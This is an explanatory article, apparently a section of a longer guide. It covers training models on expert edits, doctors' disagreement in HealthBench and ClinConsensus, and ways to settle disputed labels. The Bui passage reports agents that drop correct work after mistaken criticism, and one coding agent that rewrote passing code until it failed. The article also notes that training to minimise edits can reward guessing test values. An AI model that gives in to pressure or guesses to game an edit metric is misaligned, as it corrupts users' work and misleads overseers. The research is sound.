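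The simulated edits are the study's main weakness. By the tagger's count, GPT-5.5 made between 23 and 25 edits to the average draft, and Qwen's drafts nearly tripled from 107 words to 305. The physicians at Davis changed a median of 9% of the words in their notes. With lighter editing, training would probably bring both smaller gains and less harm, but the study cannot show how much less. MIMIC-III may also lack some notes that the clinicians could read at the time, which would make some of their grounded statements look ungrounded. And because the same model simulated and classified the edits, they may have been easier for it to classify than real ones. The researchers repeated the filtering with another company's model, Claude Opus 4.8, and report that the main findings largely held.

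All six researchers have ties to Abridge, which sells AI scribe software, and the two lead researchers did the work as interns there. The finding does little to promote the product, since it suggests that the company cannot simply train on its customers' edits. But the 30,000 encounters are private, so nobody else can check the 45% estimate.

### Three ways to learn from a draft and its edited version

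Jeong and colleagues trained their models to imitate the edited text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) compares this with two other ways of using the same data. Below, *x* is the input, *y* is the model's draft and *y′* is the expert's edited version. *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, and *p₀* is the probability that the original model gave it.

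**Imitate the edit.** This is supervised fine-tuning with the edited text as the approved output, so training maximises the sum, over all the examples, of

log *p*(*y′* | *x*)

The method does not use the draft, so the model cannot learn what the expert objected to. If the expert fixed one mistake and left another, training encourages both the correction and the remaining mistake.

**Prefer the edit to the draft.** Training makes the edited text more probable relative to the draft. A common way to do this is *direct preference optimisation*, which maximises the sum of

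log σ( β × [ log( *p*(*y′* | *x*) / *p₀*(*y′* | *x*) ) − log( *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p₀*(*y* | *x*) ) ] )

Here σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, *p* equals *p₀*, so the bracket is zero and σ is 0.5. As training makes the edited text more likely relative to the draft, σ moves towards 1. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original model. This method requires only that the edited text is better than the draft, so the model can learn from an edit that fixes one of two mistakes.

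**Reduce the editing.** The organisation measures how much the expert changed, for example by counting the words inserted, deleted or replaced. It trains a second model to predict this cost, *c*(*x*, *y*), for any draft. Reinforcement learning then trains the drafting model to minimise the average of

*c*(*x*, *y*) + β × log( *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p₀*(*y* | *x*) )

over drafts that it writes itself. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model. This method assumes that the amount of editing shows how bad a draft was, which is often false. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg takes one word, while rephrasing a harmless paragraph may take forty.

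The methods also treat unedited drafts differently. Imitation treats them as approved work and makes them more probable. The cost method gives them a perfect score of zero. Preference learning ignores them, because the draft and the edited version are identical and the bracket stays at zero whatever the model does. This is an advantage when many drafts went unedited only because nobody read them.

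None of the three solves the problem of ungrounded edits. Preference learning also favours the version with the X-ray result. Training a model to minimise editing can even encourage it to guess. Suppose doctors often add a two-word statement such as "Potassium 4.6". If the draft leaves it out, the doctor has to insert two words, but if the draft contains a wrong value, she has to replace only one. If the draft includes a value for a patient who had no test, she has to delete two words. Even if every guess is wrong, guessing reduces the average amount of editing when doctors add such a result to more than two thirds of notes. Reversing the ungrounded edits before training would help with preference learning as well, although neither group of researchers tested the combination.

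### When each method works

Misra and colleagues prove how much error each method can leave, given some assumptions about the editor. They assume the editor has at least probability γ of producing the ideal answer from any draft. They also assume that editors change a worse answer into a better one more often than the reverse, by a ratio that depends on the difference in quality.

With enough examples, imitation then brings the model to within a small error of the ideal, plus a term that grows with

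(1 − γ) × *D*

where *D* is the distance between the original model and the ideal one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *D* is 0.5, this product is 0.05 for a thorough editor with a γ of 0.9, and 0.40 for a casual one with a γ of 0.2. More data reduces the small error but leaves this term unchanged. Imitation therefore suits experts who finish the job, or a model that was already good.

The guarantee for preference learning has no such term, so in theory many partial edits can be enough. But the drafts and edits have to cover the kinds of answer the model might write, and preference learning needs more examples as that coverage gets worse. The cost method also avoids the term. It works best when the amount of editing depends on the draft in a simple way and the original model already writes good drafts sometimes.

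The "ideal" model in these proofs is, roughly, the one whose drafts people edit least, among models that stay close to the original. It is not necessarily the most accurate one. For example, the ophthalmologist who left "one week" in a draft, though he would have said two, would count as having found nothing to improve.

To test the theory, the researchers had an 8-billion-weight model write summaries and emails and a larger model edit them according to hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. A thorough editor applied all the preferences for a text, while a partial editor applied a random selection each time. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each editor. They then measured how much the thorough editor still had to change in 200 new texts, as a share of the draft's length, so lower numbers are better.

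| Method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choose between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for imitation mostly matched the theory. It worked well on summaries when the training edits came from the thorough editor and made almost no difference when they came from the partial one. Preference learning did better on emails, but on summaries edited by the thorough editor it was worse than no training. Models trained with preference learning tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetition from all the methods' outputs before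 scoring them. They did not test the cost method, because it was too difficult to implement.

Combining the methods helped most with summaries. The combined training maximises both objectives together, as the preference objective plus a weighted share of the imitation objective. (The paper's formula has a minimum instead of a maximum, apparently by mistake.) It reduced the editing of summaries to 0.21, less than half the figure for imitation alone. But on emails from the partial editor it was barely better than no training, perhaps because the researchers chose the wrong weight.

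The last row of the table shows a more cautious approach. The organisation trains several models, tries them all in real work, and gradually favours the one whose drafts need the least editing, while still trying the others occasionally. This approach never came first, because the weaker models had to write some of the drafts, but it was at most about 0.16 behind the best method in any of the four settings. The largest gap was also about 0.16 for the two objectives together, compared with 0.58 for imitation and 0.87 for preference learning. The pattern was similar when a different model did the editing in the test.

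The editors in this experiment were all simulated and their preferences concerned style, so nearly every edit was the personal kind that Jeong and colleagues tried to remove. The two studies have different aims. A model that writes for one person should learn that person's taste, and Misra and colleagues show that it can. Their results provide much less evidence about whether any of these methods would teach a model to get a dose right.

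### Corrections that are themselves wrong

Experts can also change a right answer to a wrong one. Misra and colleagues' assumptions allow for occasional mistakes, as long as experts improve drafts more often than they make them worse. These assumptions do not help if most experts share a false belief, because the model will learn it.

Whether to accept a doubtful correction depends on two possible losses. If *m* is the probability that the correction is mistaken, then

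expected cost of accepting it = *m* × cost of spoiling a correct answer

expected cost of refusing it = (1 − *m*) × cost of leaving a real error

Suppose expense software approves a client dinner at $90 a head, and an auditor objects that the limit is $75. The company raised the limit recently, and about 10% of such objections rely on the old policy. Rejecting a valid claim costs $40 in staff time and annoyance, and paying an invalid one costs $15. The expected cost is 0.10 × $40 = $4.00 if the company accepts the correction and 0.90 × $15 = $13.50 if it refuses. The company should therefore accept such corrections unless more than about 27% of them are mistaken. But if somebody can look up the current limit for $3, the company should do that instead.

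Checking is much more worthwhile when the correction will affect later work. If the company turns the objection into a standing rule that applies to 200 claims, the expected cost rises to $800 for accepting it and $2,700 for refusing it, while looking up the limit still costs $3.

Agents face the same trade-off when a user criticises their work in the middle of a task. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, calls it a *false reversal* when mistaken criticism leads an agent to spoil correct work, and a *missed correction* when valid criticism leaves an error in place. If *q* is the share of criticism that is mistaken, the average cost per criticism is

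*q* × cost of a false reversal × false reversal rate + (1 − *q*) × cost of a missed correction × missed correction rate

Bui had five of Google's Gemini models each defend 20 finished reports and calculations, for a total of 100 trials. In 75 trials, a simulated user wrongly objected to correct work, and in the other 25 the user gave a valid correction to flawed work. The models went through these trials both without keeping any record and while recording their main claims, the evidence for each and their confidence in it, either before or after they read the criticism. The dollar figures in the table below are illustrative and assume that one criticism in five is mistaken and that a false reversal costs $100.

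| When the model recorded its claims | Spoiled correct work | Fixed real errors | Average cost if a missed correction costs $100 | Average cost if it costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 | $14.13 | $26.93 |
| After reading the criticism | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 | $12.27 | $25.07 |
| Before reading the criticism | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 | $8.80 | $34.40 |

Recording the evidence beforehand prevented most false reversals, but recording it afterwards helped little. This resembles the remedy for anchoring, in which experts give their own answer before they see the model's. But the method that ranks best when both errors count equally ranks worst when a missed correction counts five times as much. The ranking changes because the models fixed 23 flawed reports instead of 24. That difference is too small to settle which method an organisation should use, but it does show that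 the false reversal rate alone is not enough to choose one.

Other experiments by Bui give a stronger reason for caution. Recording claims first made results worse on financial questions where the models' first answers were often wrong and more than 70% of the replies contained a helpful hint. Gemini 3.8 Flash's pass rate fell from 74% to 42%. Prompts that told models to stand firm reduced false reversals, but only by making the models reject more valid hints too.

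The newest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, spoiled none of the 15 correct reports even without a record, so blunt objections may be becoming less of a problem. But in a separate test on computer code, it withdrew about 10% of its correct judgements after a complaint that gave no reason. Bui works for Google and tested only Google's models. The mistaken criticism was usually a brief objection with no supporting detail, whereas a mistaken expert will often give a plausible reason, which should be harder to resist.

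One of Bui's coding sessions shows the danger of storing corrections without checking them. The agent had met all six goals of its task and rightly kept its work after a vague complaint. But its next record listed that complaint as evidence that the code needed revision. When the user complained again, the agent rewrote the code, which then failed to meet five of the six goals. A company can guard against this by storing the reason for each correction and marking corrections that nobody has confirmed.

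## Why qualified experts disagree, and how to measure it

An organisation can ask a second expert to confirm a correction, but the second expert may disagree with the first. The record then contains one pass and one fail, but not the reason they disagreed. One of them may have made a slip, or assumed something the other did not. They may have read the rule differently, or they may hold different views of what good work is. The right remedy depends on the cause. For example, rewriting a rule will not prevent slips, and getting a third opinion will not clarify an unclear rule.

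### Four causes of a split verdict

A *slip* is a verdict that the expert would withdraw after a second look. Lawyers in a court case may have to sort thousands of documents into those they must hand to the other side and those they can keep. In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2012) ask whether inconsistent verdicts in this sorting come from differences of opinion or from human error. Suppose a lawyer marks an email as irrelevant because she overlooked the contract attached to it. She would change her mark if a colleague pointed out the attachment, so this is human error. An organisation can look for slips by giving experts some of the same items again a few weeks later, without showing them their earlier marks.

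A *missing fact* is a relevant fact that the material leaves out, so each expert has to assume it. Suppose a patient asks which painkiller to take for a sore back, and the model recommends ibuprofen. One doctor assumes the patient is a healthy adult and passes the answer. Another fails it because the patient may be taking a blood thinner, which would make ibuprofen risky. The two doctors would probably agree if they knew which medicines the patient took, so the way to test for a missing fact is to add it and have them mark the answer again.

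An *unclear rule* leaves experts to decide for themselves what it requires. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba's Chinese test of medical answers, describes a question about a patient with long-standing diabetes, chest tightness and high blood pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a plausible overview that covered the warning signs. Many of the marking criteria required specific advice, such as which symptoms make it an emergency, but the answer only implied some of this advice or gave it in general terms. Two groups of physicians differed on whether that was enough. Their marks agreed far more closely on Grok 4.1 Fast's answer to the same question. One can test whether the unclear rule caused the disagreement by stating whether implied advice counts and then repeating the marking.

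Experts who have the same facts, understand the rule and have made no slip can still disagree because of a *real difference of judgement*. For example, treating a brain aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, can injure the patient, but leaving it alone risks a bleed. If two doctors weigh those risks differently, more facts or clearer wording won't settle their dispute. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviews a survey in which a fairly uniform group of physicians decided how to manage such cases. In at least a third of the cases, 10% or more of the physicians chose the opposite of the majority.

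However, a single survey cannot show that such views are settled. In another study in the same review, surgeons gave their opinions on 19 situations more than once. In 12 of the 19, at least a fifth of the responses changed. Two surgeons who disagree in one survey might therefore have agreed in an earlier one.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of outputs on which two experts give the same verdict. Suppose two experts mark 100 outputs. They agree on passing 70 and failing 10, and each passes 10 that the other fails, so their raw agreement is 80%.

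Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Each expert passed 80 of the 100 outputs. If they had chosen those 80 at random, both would have passed about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the outputs and both would have failed about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the experts got from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

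κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Kappa depends heavily on the share of outputs that pass.

| Both pass | Both fail | Split evenly | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 68% | 0.375 |
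| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

The experts in the last row agree most often but have the lowest kappa, because they never agree that an output is bad. An organisation whose system is mostly right will often be in this position, so it should also measure agreement on failures alone. In the worked example, each expert failed 20 outputs, but only 10 outputs were failed by both, so each expert confirmed only half of the other's failures. For an organisation that wants to find errors, this is more informative than the 80% overall agreement.

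The thresholds for a good kappa are set by convention. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites field trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5, which treated 0.60 to 0.79 as very good and anything below 0.20 as unacceptable. The kappa for major depression was 0.28, even though the clinicians had structured criteria for diagnosing it.

When more than two experts mark an output, one can count the share of pairs that disagree. If *n* experts mark it, this share is

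*D* = 2 × passes × fails / ( *n* × (*n* − 1) )

For a 2 to 1 split, *D* is 2 × 2 × 1 / (3 × 2), or two thirds, because two of the three pairs of experts disagree. A 4 to 1 split gives 0.4, and a 1 to 1 split gives 1.

A simpler measure, the share of outputs on which any expert dissents, rises with the number of experts. If each expert independently has a 10% chance of giving the unusual verdict, two experts will split on 18% of outputs and five experts on 41%. The average of *D* is 18% in both cases. A dispute rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many experts judged each output.

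Agreement also depends on what the experts judge. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compares rankings of primary care physicians and two AI systems in ten scenarios, each completed by two patient actors. Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.915 for the total score on a checklist specific to each case and 0.712 for physical examinations. Reliability was poor for more subjective qualities, such as explaining information clearly and addressing the patient's concerns. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the result fits the common experience that people agree more easily on whether a doctor did something than on how well the doctor did it.

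### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of variation between judgements that ought to be the same. *Level noise* is a difference in average strictness, as between a tough judge and a lenient one. *Pattern noise* is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. In a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein describe a judge who is generally lenient but less so when the victim was especially vulnerable. *Occasion noise* is variation in one person's judgements, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days (strategy+business, *How noisy is your company*).

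Suppose two auditors rate how serious a problem each of three expense claims is, from 0 to 10.

| Claim | Auditor A | Auditor B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client dinner | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Taxi | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Hotel | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The average gap of two points is level noise. If the auditors differed only in strictness, A would be two points higher on every claim. The gap for the taxi is four points above that average, and the gap for the hotel is four points below it. These departures are pattern noise. They may include occasion noise, which the book treats as part of pattern noise. If A gives the taxi a 5 when she sees it again a month later, three points of the original gap did not reflect a lasting difference between the auditors.

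An organisation can correct level noise by adjusting for each expert's average, and reduce occasion noise by averaging several marks. Lasting pattern noise is harder to remove because it comes from what each expert believes about particular kinds of case.

The kinds of noise do not match the causes of a split verdict one-to-one. Slips mostly appear as occasion noise, but an expert who always reads an unclear rule strictly will look like someone who is strict in general. Managers are also poor at estimating the amount of noise. Sibony and Sunstein cite a study of insurance underwriters whose judgements were five times as noisy as expected.

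### What physicians' marks in HealthBench show

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models' answers to health questions. Physicians wrote the marking criteria, and a model applies them. To check the model's marks, OpenAI had 186 physicians mark some of the answers themselves. They made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer marked against one of 34 general criteria. The physicians decided that the criterion was met 77.0% of the time, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Assuming two markers per case, those figures give a kappa of about 0.37, almost the same as in the worked example.

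Borgohain and Mariathas analysed these judgements to find out where the variation comes from. They counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and treated each mark as the sum of four parts:

mark = overall average + physician's leniency + effect of the criterion + remainder

They then estimated how much each part contributes to the variance, which measures how widely the marks spread around their average.

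| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means there was little level noise. Seven physicians stood out, but removing their marks lowered the dispute rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so an organisation would gain little here from looking for reviewers who are too harsh or too lenient. The physicians who edited notes at Davis differed much more, but they could change anything, while HealthBench's physicians answered a yes-or-no question.

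The 15.8% for criteria shows that answers meet some criteria more often than others, not that some criteria cause many more disputes. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the disputes directly, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation, depending on the method. Dispute rates ranged from 19.2% for criteria about hedging to 30.0% for those about seeking context. No medical specialty clearly had more disputes than another.

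The researchers also tried to predict which cases physicians would dispute, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used features such as the length and wording of the text scored 0.58, and one that used a numerical representation of the text's meaning scored 0.485. An organisation could not rely on either to decide which outputs need a second expert. Prediction may be easier in other work, since the researchers cite a score of 0.78 for disputes over images of diabetic eye disease.

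The quality of the answer was more informative. Borgohain and Mariathas measured it as the share of physicians' marks that were passes. Physicians disagreed on only 1.9% of cases where that share was above 94%, and on 38.5% where it was below half. In a curve fitted to all the cases, disagreement is highest in the middle of the quality range and falls towards both ends. They conclude that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between.

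This is plausible, but the two published rates show strong agreement only at the high-quality end. The curve is also partly arithmetic, because physicians cannot be split over an answer they all marked as failing. When the researchers left each case out of its own quality score, quality explained only 3.0% of the variation in disputes.

The most useful result is about missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had agreed on whether each question involved uncertainty and whether more information could have reduced it. Borgohain and Mariathas grouped the questions by these judgments and compared disputes across the groups.

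| Type of question | Cases | Disputed | Odds of a dispute, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a dispute are the number of disputed cases for each undisputed one. They are 0.39 (28 to 72) when information is missing or ambiguous, about 2.55 times the odds of 0.15 (13.2 to 86.8) when there is no uncertainty. Real medical ambiguity made no detectable difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should say medicine has no firm answer. When a patient has left out an important fact, each physician may fill the gap differently, as with the ibuprofen.

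The types of question may also differ in other ways, including the criteria physicians applied, so the comparison does not prove that adding context would halve the disputes. The groupings explain only 3.4% of the variation. Even so, an organisation can try adding missing information, which is cheaper than retraining its experts.

### Whether the limit on agreement is structural

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the ceiling on agreement is "largely structural" and that better rubrics alone will not raise it. Their main evidence is the 81.8% remainder, which nothing they tested reduced by much. But only part of that remainder is disagreement.

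The model has no term for the individual case. If two physicians both fail a dangerous answer, they agree completely, but both marks are far below the average for that criterion. The model includes the gap between their marks and the average in its unexplained variation, along with real disputes.

As a rough estimate from the published figures, about 60 of the 81.8 percentage points are disagreement over the same case, and the other 22 or so are differences between answers that physicians agreed about. Two marks have a variance of 0 if they match and 0.5 if one is 0 and the other is 1. With 22.5% of cases disputed, disagreement within cases therefore contributes about 0.225 × 0.5 = 0.11 to the total variance of 0.18, or about 62%. Subtracting the 2.4% due to physicians' leniency leaves about 60%.

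This also affects the researchers' comparison of their 2.4% with clinicians' agreement score of 0.43 in another medical test. The 2.4% is the share of variation that depends on who did the marking, while 0.43 is the share that depends on what the clinicians were marking. The comparable figure for HealthBench is about 0.38, so physicians in the two tests agreed to a similar extent.

The 60 points of real disagreement still include slips and other random error. Exactly two physicians marked 94.1% of the cases, and no physician marked the same case twice, so very different situations could produce the same dispute rate. If physicians all held the same view of every case but each made a slip 13% of the time, two of them would disagree on about 22.5% of cases. They would also disagree on 22.5% if they never made slips but the profession was evenly divided over 45% of the cases, since two physicians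 chosen at random would disagree on half of those.

If slips caused the disagreement, the majority verdict of five physicians would be wrong only about 2% of the time, and the limit on agreement would largely disappear. If the profession were evenly divided, extra markers would only document the division. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that they cannot separate random error from lasting differences. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest that such inconsistency might account for 20% to 40% of the remainder, but they have no repeated marks to check this against.

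The researchers compared the criteria as the physicians had received them, and found slightly more disputes where the wording called for a value judgement. They did not rewrite any criteria and have physicians mark the same answers again, so they did not test whether better rules would reduce disputes. However, their finding about missing context suggests that at least some disputes are avoidable.

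An organisation can measure its own experts more directly. It could have three experts independently mark the same 100 outputs, then each re-mark 30 of them a month later, for a total of 390 marks. Reversals on the repeated outputs would show how consistent each expert is. The experts could then discuss a sample of the remaining disagreements and say whether they had assumed different facts, read the rule differently or simply judged the output differently. This would be much easier if each expert wrote down a reason when marking.

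### Agreement between groups of experts

The agreement reported in ClinConsensus looks better than HealthBench's. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians mark 11 models' answers to 250 medical cases against 30 yes-or-no criteria per case. This produced 82,500 pairs of marks, with one mark from each group in every pair.

The researchers measured agreement with *macro-F1*, which gives passes and fails equal weight. It takes the F1 score for each verdict and averages the two:

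F1 for passes = 2 × both pass / (2 × both pass + splits)

F1 for fails = 2 × both fail / (2 × both fail + splits)

In the worked example with 100 outputs, F1 is 140/160 = 0.875 for passes and 20/40 = 0.5 for fails, so macro-F1 is about 0.69.

Agreement between the two groups ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model had written the answers, and averaged 0.772. Borgohain and Mariathas report agreement of 0.57 to 0.73 between pairs of physicians, depending on the HealthBench theme. The higher average doesn't show that the Chinese physicians agreed more, because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, they measured agreement between groups and not between individuals.

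Two groups can agree much more often than two individuals. Suppose 60% of the physicians in each group would pass a particular answer. Two physicians chosen at random would disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, but if each group recorded its majority view, both would pass the answer. ClinConsensus did not use majority votes, but each group had checkers as well as annotators. A slip corrected by a checker would no longer count as a disagreement, although two physicians working alone might well have disagreed.

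Comparing groups can also make agreement look worse. Of the 90 physicians in one group, 80 were residents, who are still in specialist training, while the other group of 45 had no residents. Differences in training or instructions could have led one whole group to read a criterion differently from the other. On the answer about the diabetic patient, macro-F1 was 0.253. A score of 0.25 would result if one group passed all 30 criteria and the other passed ten. One group may therefore have accepted implied advice for almost every criterion while the other did not.

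Agreement also varied by model. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, agreement scored below 0.6 in more than 28% of cases, compared with 5.3% to 6.5% for the three models on which the groups agreed most. Zheng and colleagues attribute many of these low scores to plausible answers that left important points implicit.

The number of physicians who marked each model's answers also varied, from 14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 47 for DeepSeek V3.2. Some of the variation in results may therefore come from who did the marking.

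Much of ClinConsensus's apparent advantage over HealthBench comes from its more evenly balanced verdicts. Its two groups judged criteria to be met 51.0% and 54.3% of the time, compared with 77.0% in HealthBench, and macro-F1 tends to be lower when one verdict is much rarer than the other. Raw agreement, calculated from the published figures, was roughly 77% in ClinConsensus and 77.5% in HealthBench. The Chinese groups therefore disagreed about as often as HealthBench's individual physicians did, even though checkers had reviewed some of the groups' marks. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers are interchangeable should compare individuals' marks before anybody checks them.

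## Deciding disputed cases

When experts disagree about a case, the organisation still has to act on it. *Adjudication* is any procedure that turns differing verdicts into one recorded decision. One person can decide, the experts can vote, they can discuss the case until they agree, or someone can rewrite the rule that caused the disagreement. The organisation can also record the disagreement alongside the decision.

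### One named expert

The simplest procedure is to give one expert the final say. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide based on a course for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends this for most small and medium-sized companies and calls the expert a "benevolent dictator". Colleagues can advise, but the expert decides, which avoids weeks of negotiation over labels. The guide adds that if a company seems to need five experts to judge a single interaction, its product's scope may be too broad. It presents this advice as strong opinion from experience and reports no comparison with other procedures.

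The drawback of using one expert is that her mistakes can go unnoticed. If she wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together, every label in the golden set that depends on this belief will be wrong, and there will be no conflicting label to reveal the error. A second expert who labels a small sample independently would give some protection.

A single decision-maker makes most sense for questions of policy. Suppose a client brings his wife to a business dinner, and the expense policy covers "client meals" without mentioning spouses. The head of finance has the authority to decide whether the company will pay for her meal, regardless of how a poll of auditors would turn out.

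### Majority votes and weighted votes

A majority vote is useful when experts make occasional, unrelated mistakes. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

The experts can vote without meeting, so that a senior or talkative colleague cannot sway the others. But a simple vote gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Suppose expert A is right 90% of the time, and experts B and C are each right 60% of the time. Their majority is right only 79% of the time, so the organisation would do better to ask A alone.

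A weighted vote corrects this by giving each expert a weight that depends on accuracy, *a*:

weight = log( *a* / (1 − *a*) )

With natural logarithms, A's weight is log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20, while B and C each have a weight of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. B and C have a combined weight of 0.81, so A outvotes them. At least six experts with B and C's accuracy would have to agree to outvote A.

The weights come from the rules of probability. A's vote multiplies the odds of the verdict it supports by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and a vote from B or C multiplies them by 1.5. Adding the logarithms of these factors is equivalent to multiplying the odds by them. The results below are for the case where a pass and a fail are equally likely before anyone votes.

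| Votes | Odds that A is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B and C both agree with A | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 20 to 1 | 95% |
| One agrees and one disagrees | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| B and C both disagree with A | 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1 | 80% |

B and C never change the verdict here, but they do show which of A's verdicts most need a second look.

The decision also depends on how often outputs are good. If 95% are good, the odds that an output is good start at 19 to 1. When A fails an output that B and C pass, those odds are still 19 × 2.25 / 9, or nearly 5 to 1. The output is probably fine, although the organisation may want to check it anyway if a missed error would be expensive.

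### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Calculating these weights requires knowing each expert's accuracy, which is hard to measure while the organisation is still building its answer key. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method, developed for patient records, that estimates each observer's error rates when the true answers are unknown.

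*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) sets out the method's two steps. One step uses the current estimates of the experts' reliability to calculate the probability of each answer in each case. The other uses those probabilities to re-estimate the experts' reliability. The steps alternate until the estimates settle.

An organisation could start with the majority verdicts as provisional answers. Over a very large number of cases, A would match the majority 82% of the time, and B and C would each match it 76%. If the organisation used those figures as accuracies, B and C together would still outvote A. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". A begins to outvote B and C after six rounds, and the estimates slowly approach the true accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%.

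It works because the pattern of agreement contains information about accuracy. If two experts make independent mistakes and are equally accurate on good and bad outputs, then

2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1) × (2*a*₂ − 1)

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are their accuracies. A agrees with B on 58% of cases and with C on 58%, while B and C agree with each other on only 52%. The formula turns these rates into 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. For A, this gives

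(2*a* − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

so *a* is 0.9. It could also be 0.1, because three experts who were usually wrong would produce the same pattern. The organisation has to assume that its experts do better than guessing.

It also needs a lot of data. In a sample of 100 cases, chance could move B and C's agreement rate about ten percentage points either way, which is more than the difference between 52% and 58%. A golden set of a few dozen cases is far too small to estimate weights for experts like these.

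The full method needs even more data because it estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. For pass-or-fail judgments, it estimates two numbers per expert: how often she passes good outputs and how often she passes bad ones. If auditors sort expenses into ten categories, it estimates 90 numbers per auditor. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) reports that the full method often overfits small datasets, treating chance patterns as real. A company with few experts or few cases is better off with one number per expert, or an ordinary vote.

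### Where the weights mislead

The method assumes that experts' mistakes are independent given the true answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this "a simplified version of reality" but notes that the method has proved very useful. The assumption can fail badly among colleagues. Suppose six reviewers, each 60% accurate, learned the same mistaken rule from the same manager. Their six votes multiply the odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11, which outweighs A's 9. But they are repeating one opinion, so together they should multiply the odds by only 1.5.

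The model also assumes that an expert's reliability stays constant. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that, under the model, the true label is the only feature of a case that affects an expert's answer. An expert who is right 90% of the time on routine claims therefore counts as 90% reliable on a claim unlike any she has seen. Disputed cases are often difficult, so the model will probably give her answers too much weight in them.

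The method fails most seriously when a case has no right answer, because its estimates of accuracy then mostly reflect which side has more people. Suppose three auditors always reject claims for a spouse's dinner and two always approve them, and all five agree about most other claims. The method will probably treat rejection as correct and count the two lenient auditors' approvals as errors. Because it gives each person one set of error rates, it will also reduce their influence over claims with forged receipts, which they may be better at spotting than anyone else. If the company then hires two more auditors who approve these dinners, the estimated right answer may flip to approval, although the policy has not changed.

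### What discussion adds to a vote

Experts also can't learn from a vote what they overlooked. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared voting with discussion in a study of diabetic eye disease. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form. They then reviewed every photograph they had graded differently, partly in live meetings, until they agreed.

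Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, 97 of them to a more severe grade. By the final grades, 210 photographs showed at least moderate disease, the level that calls for a referral. Each specialist had found between 74% and 82% of these, and taking their majority vote raised that to 88.1%. The specialists identified the remaining 25 only through discussion, and the majority had graded 22 of them as showing no disease.

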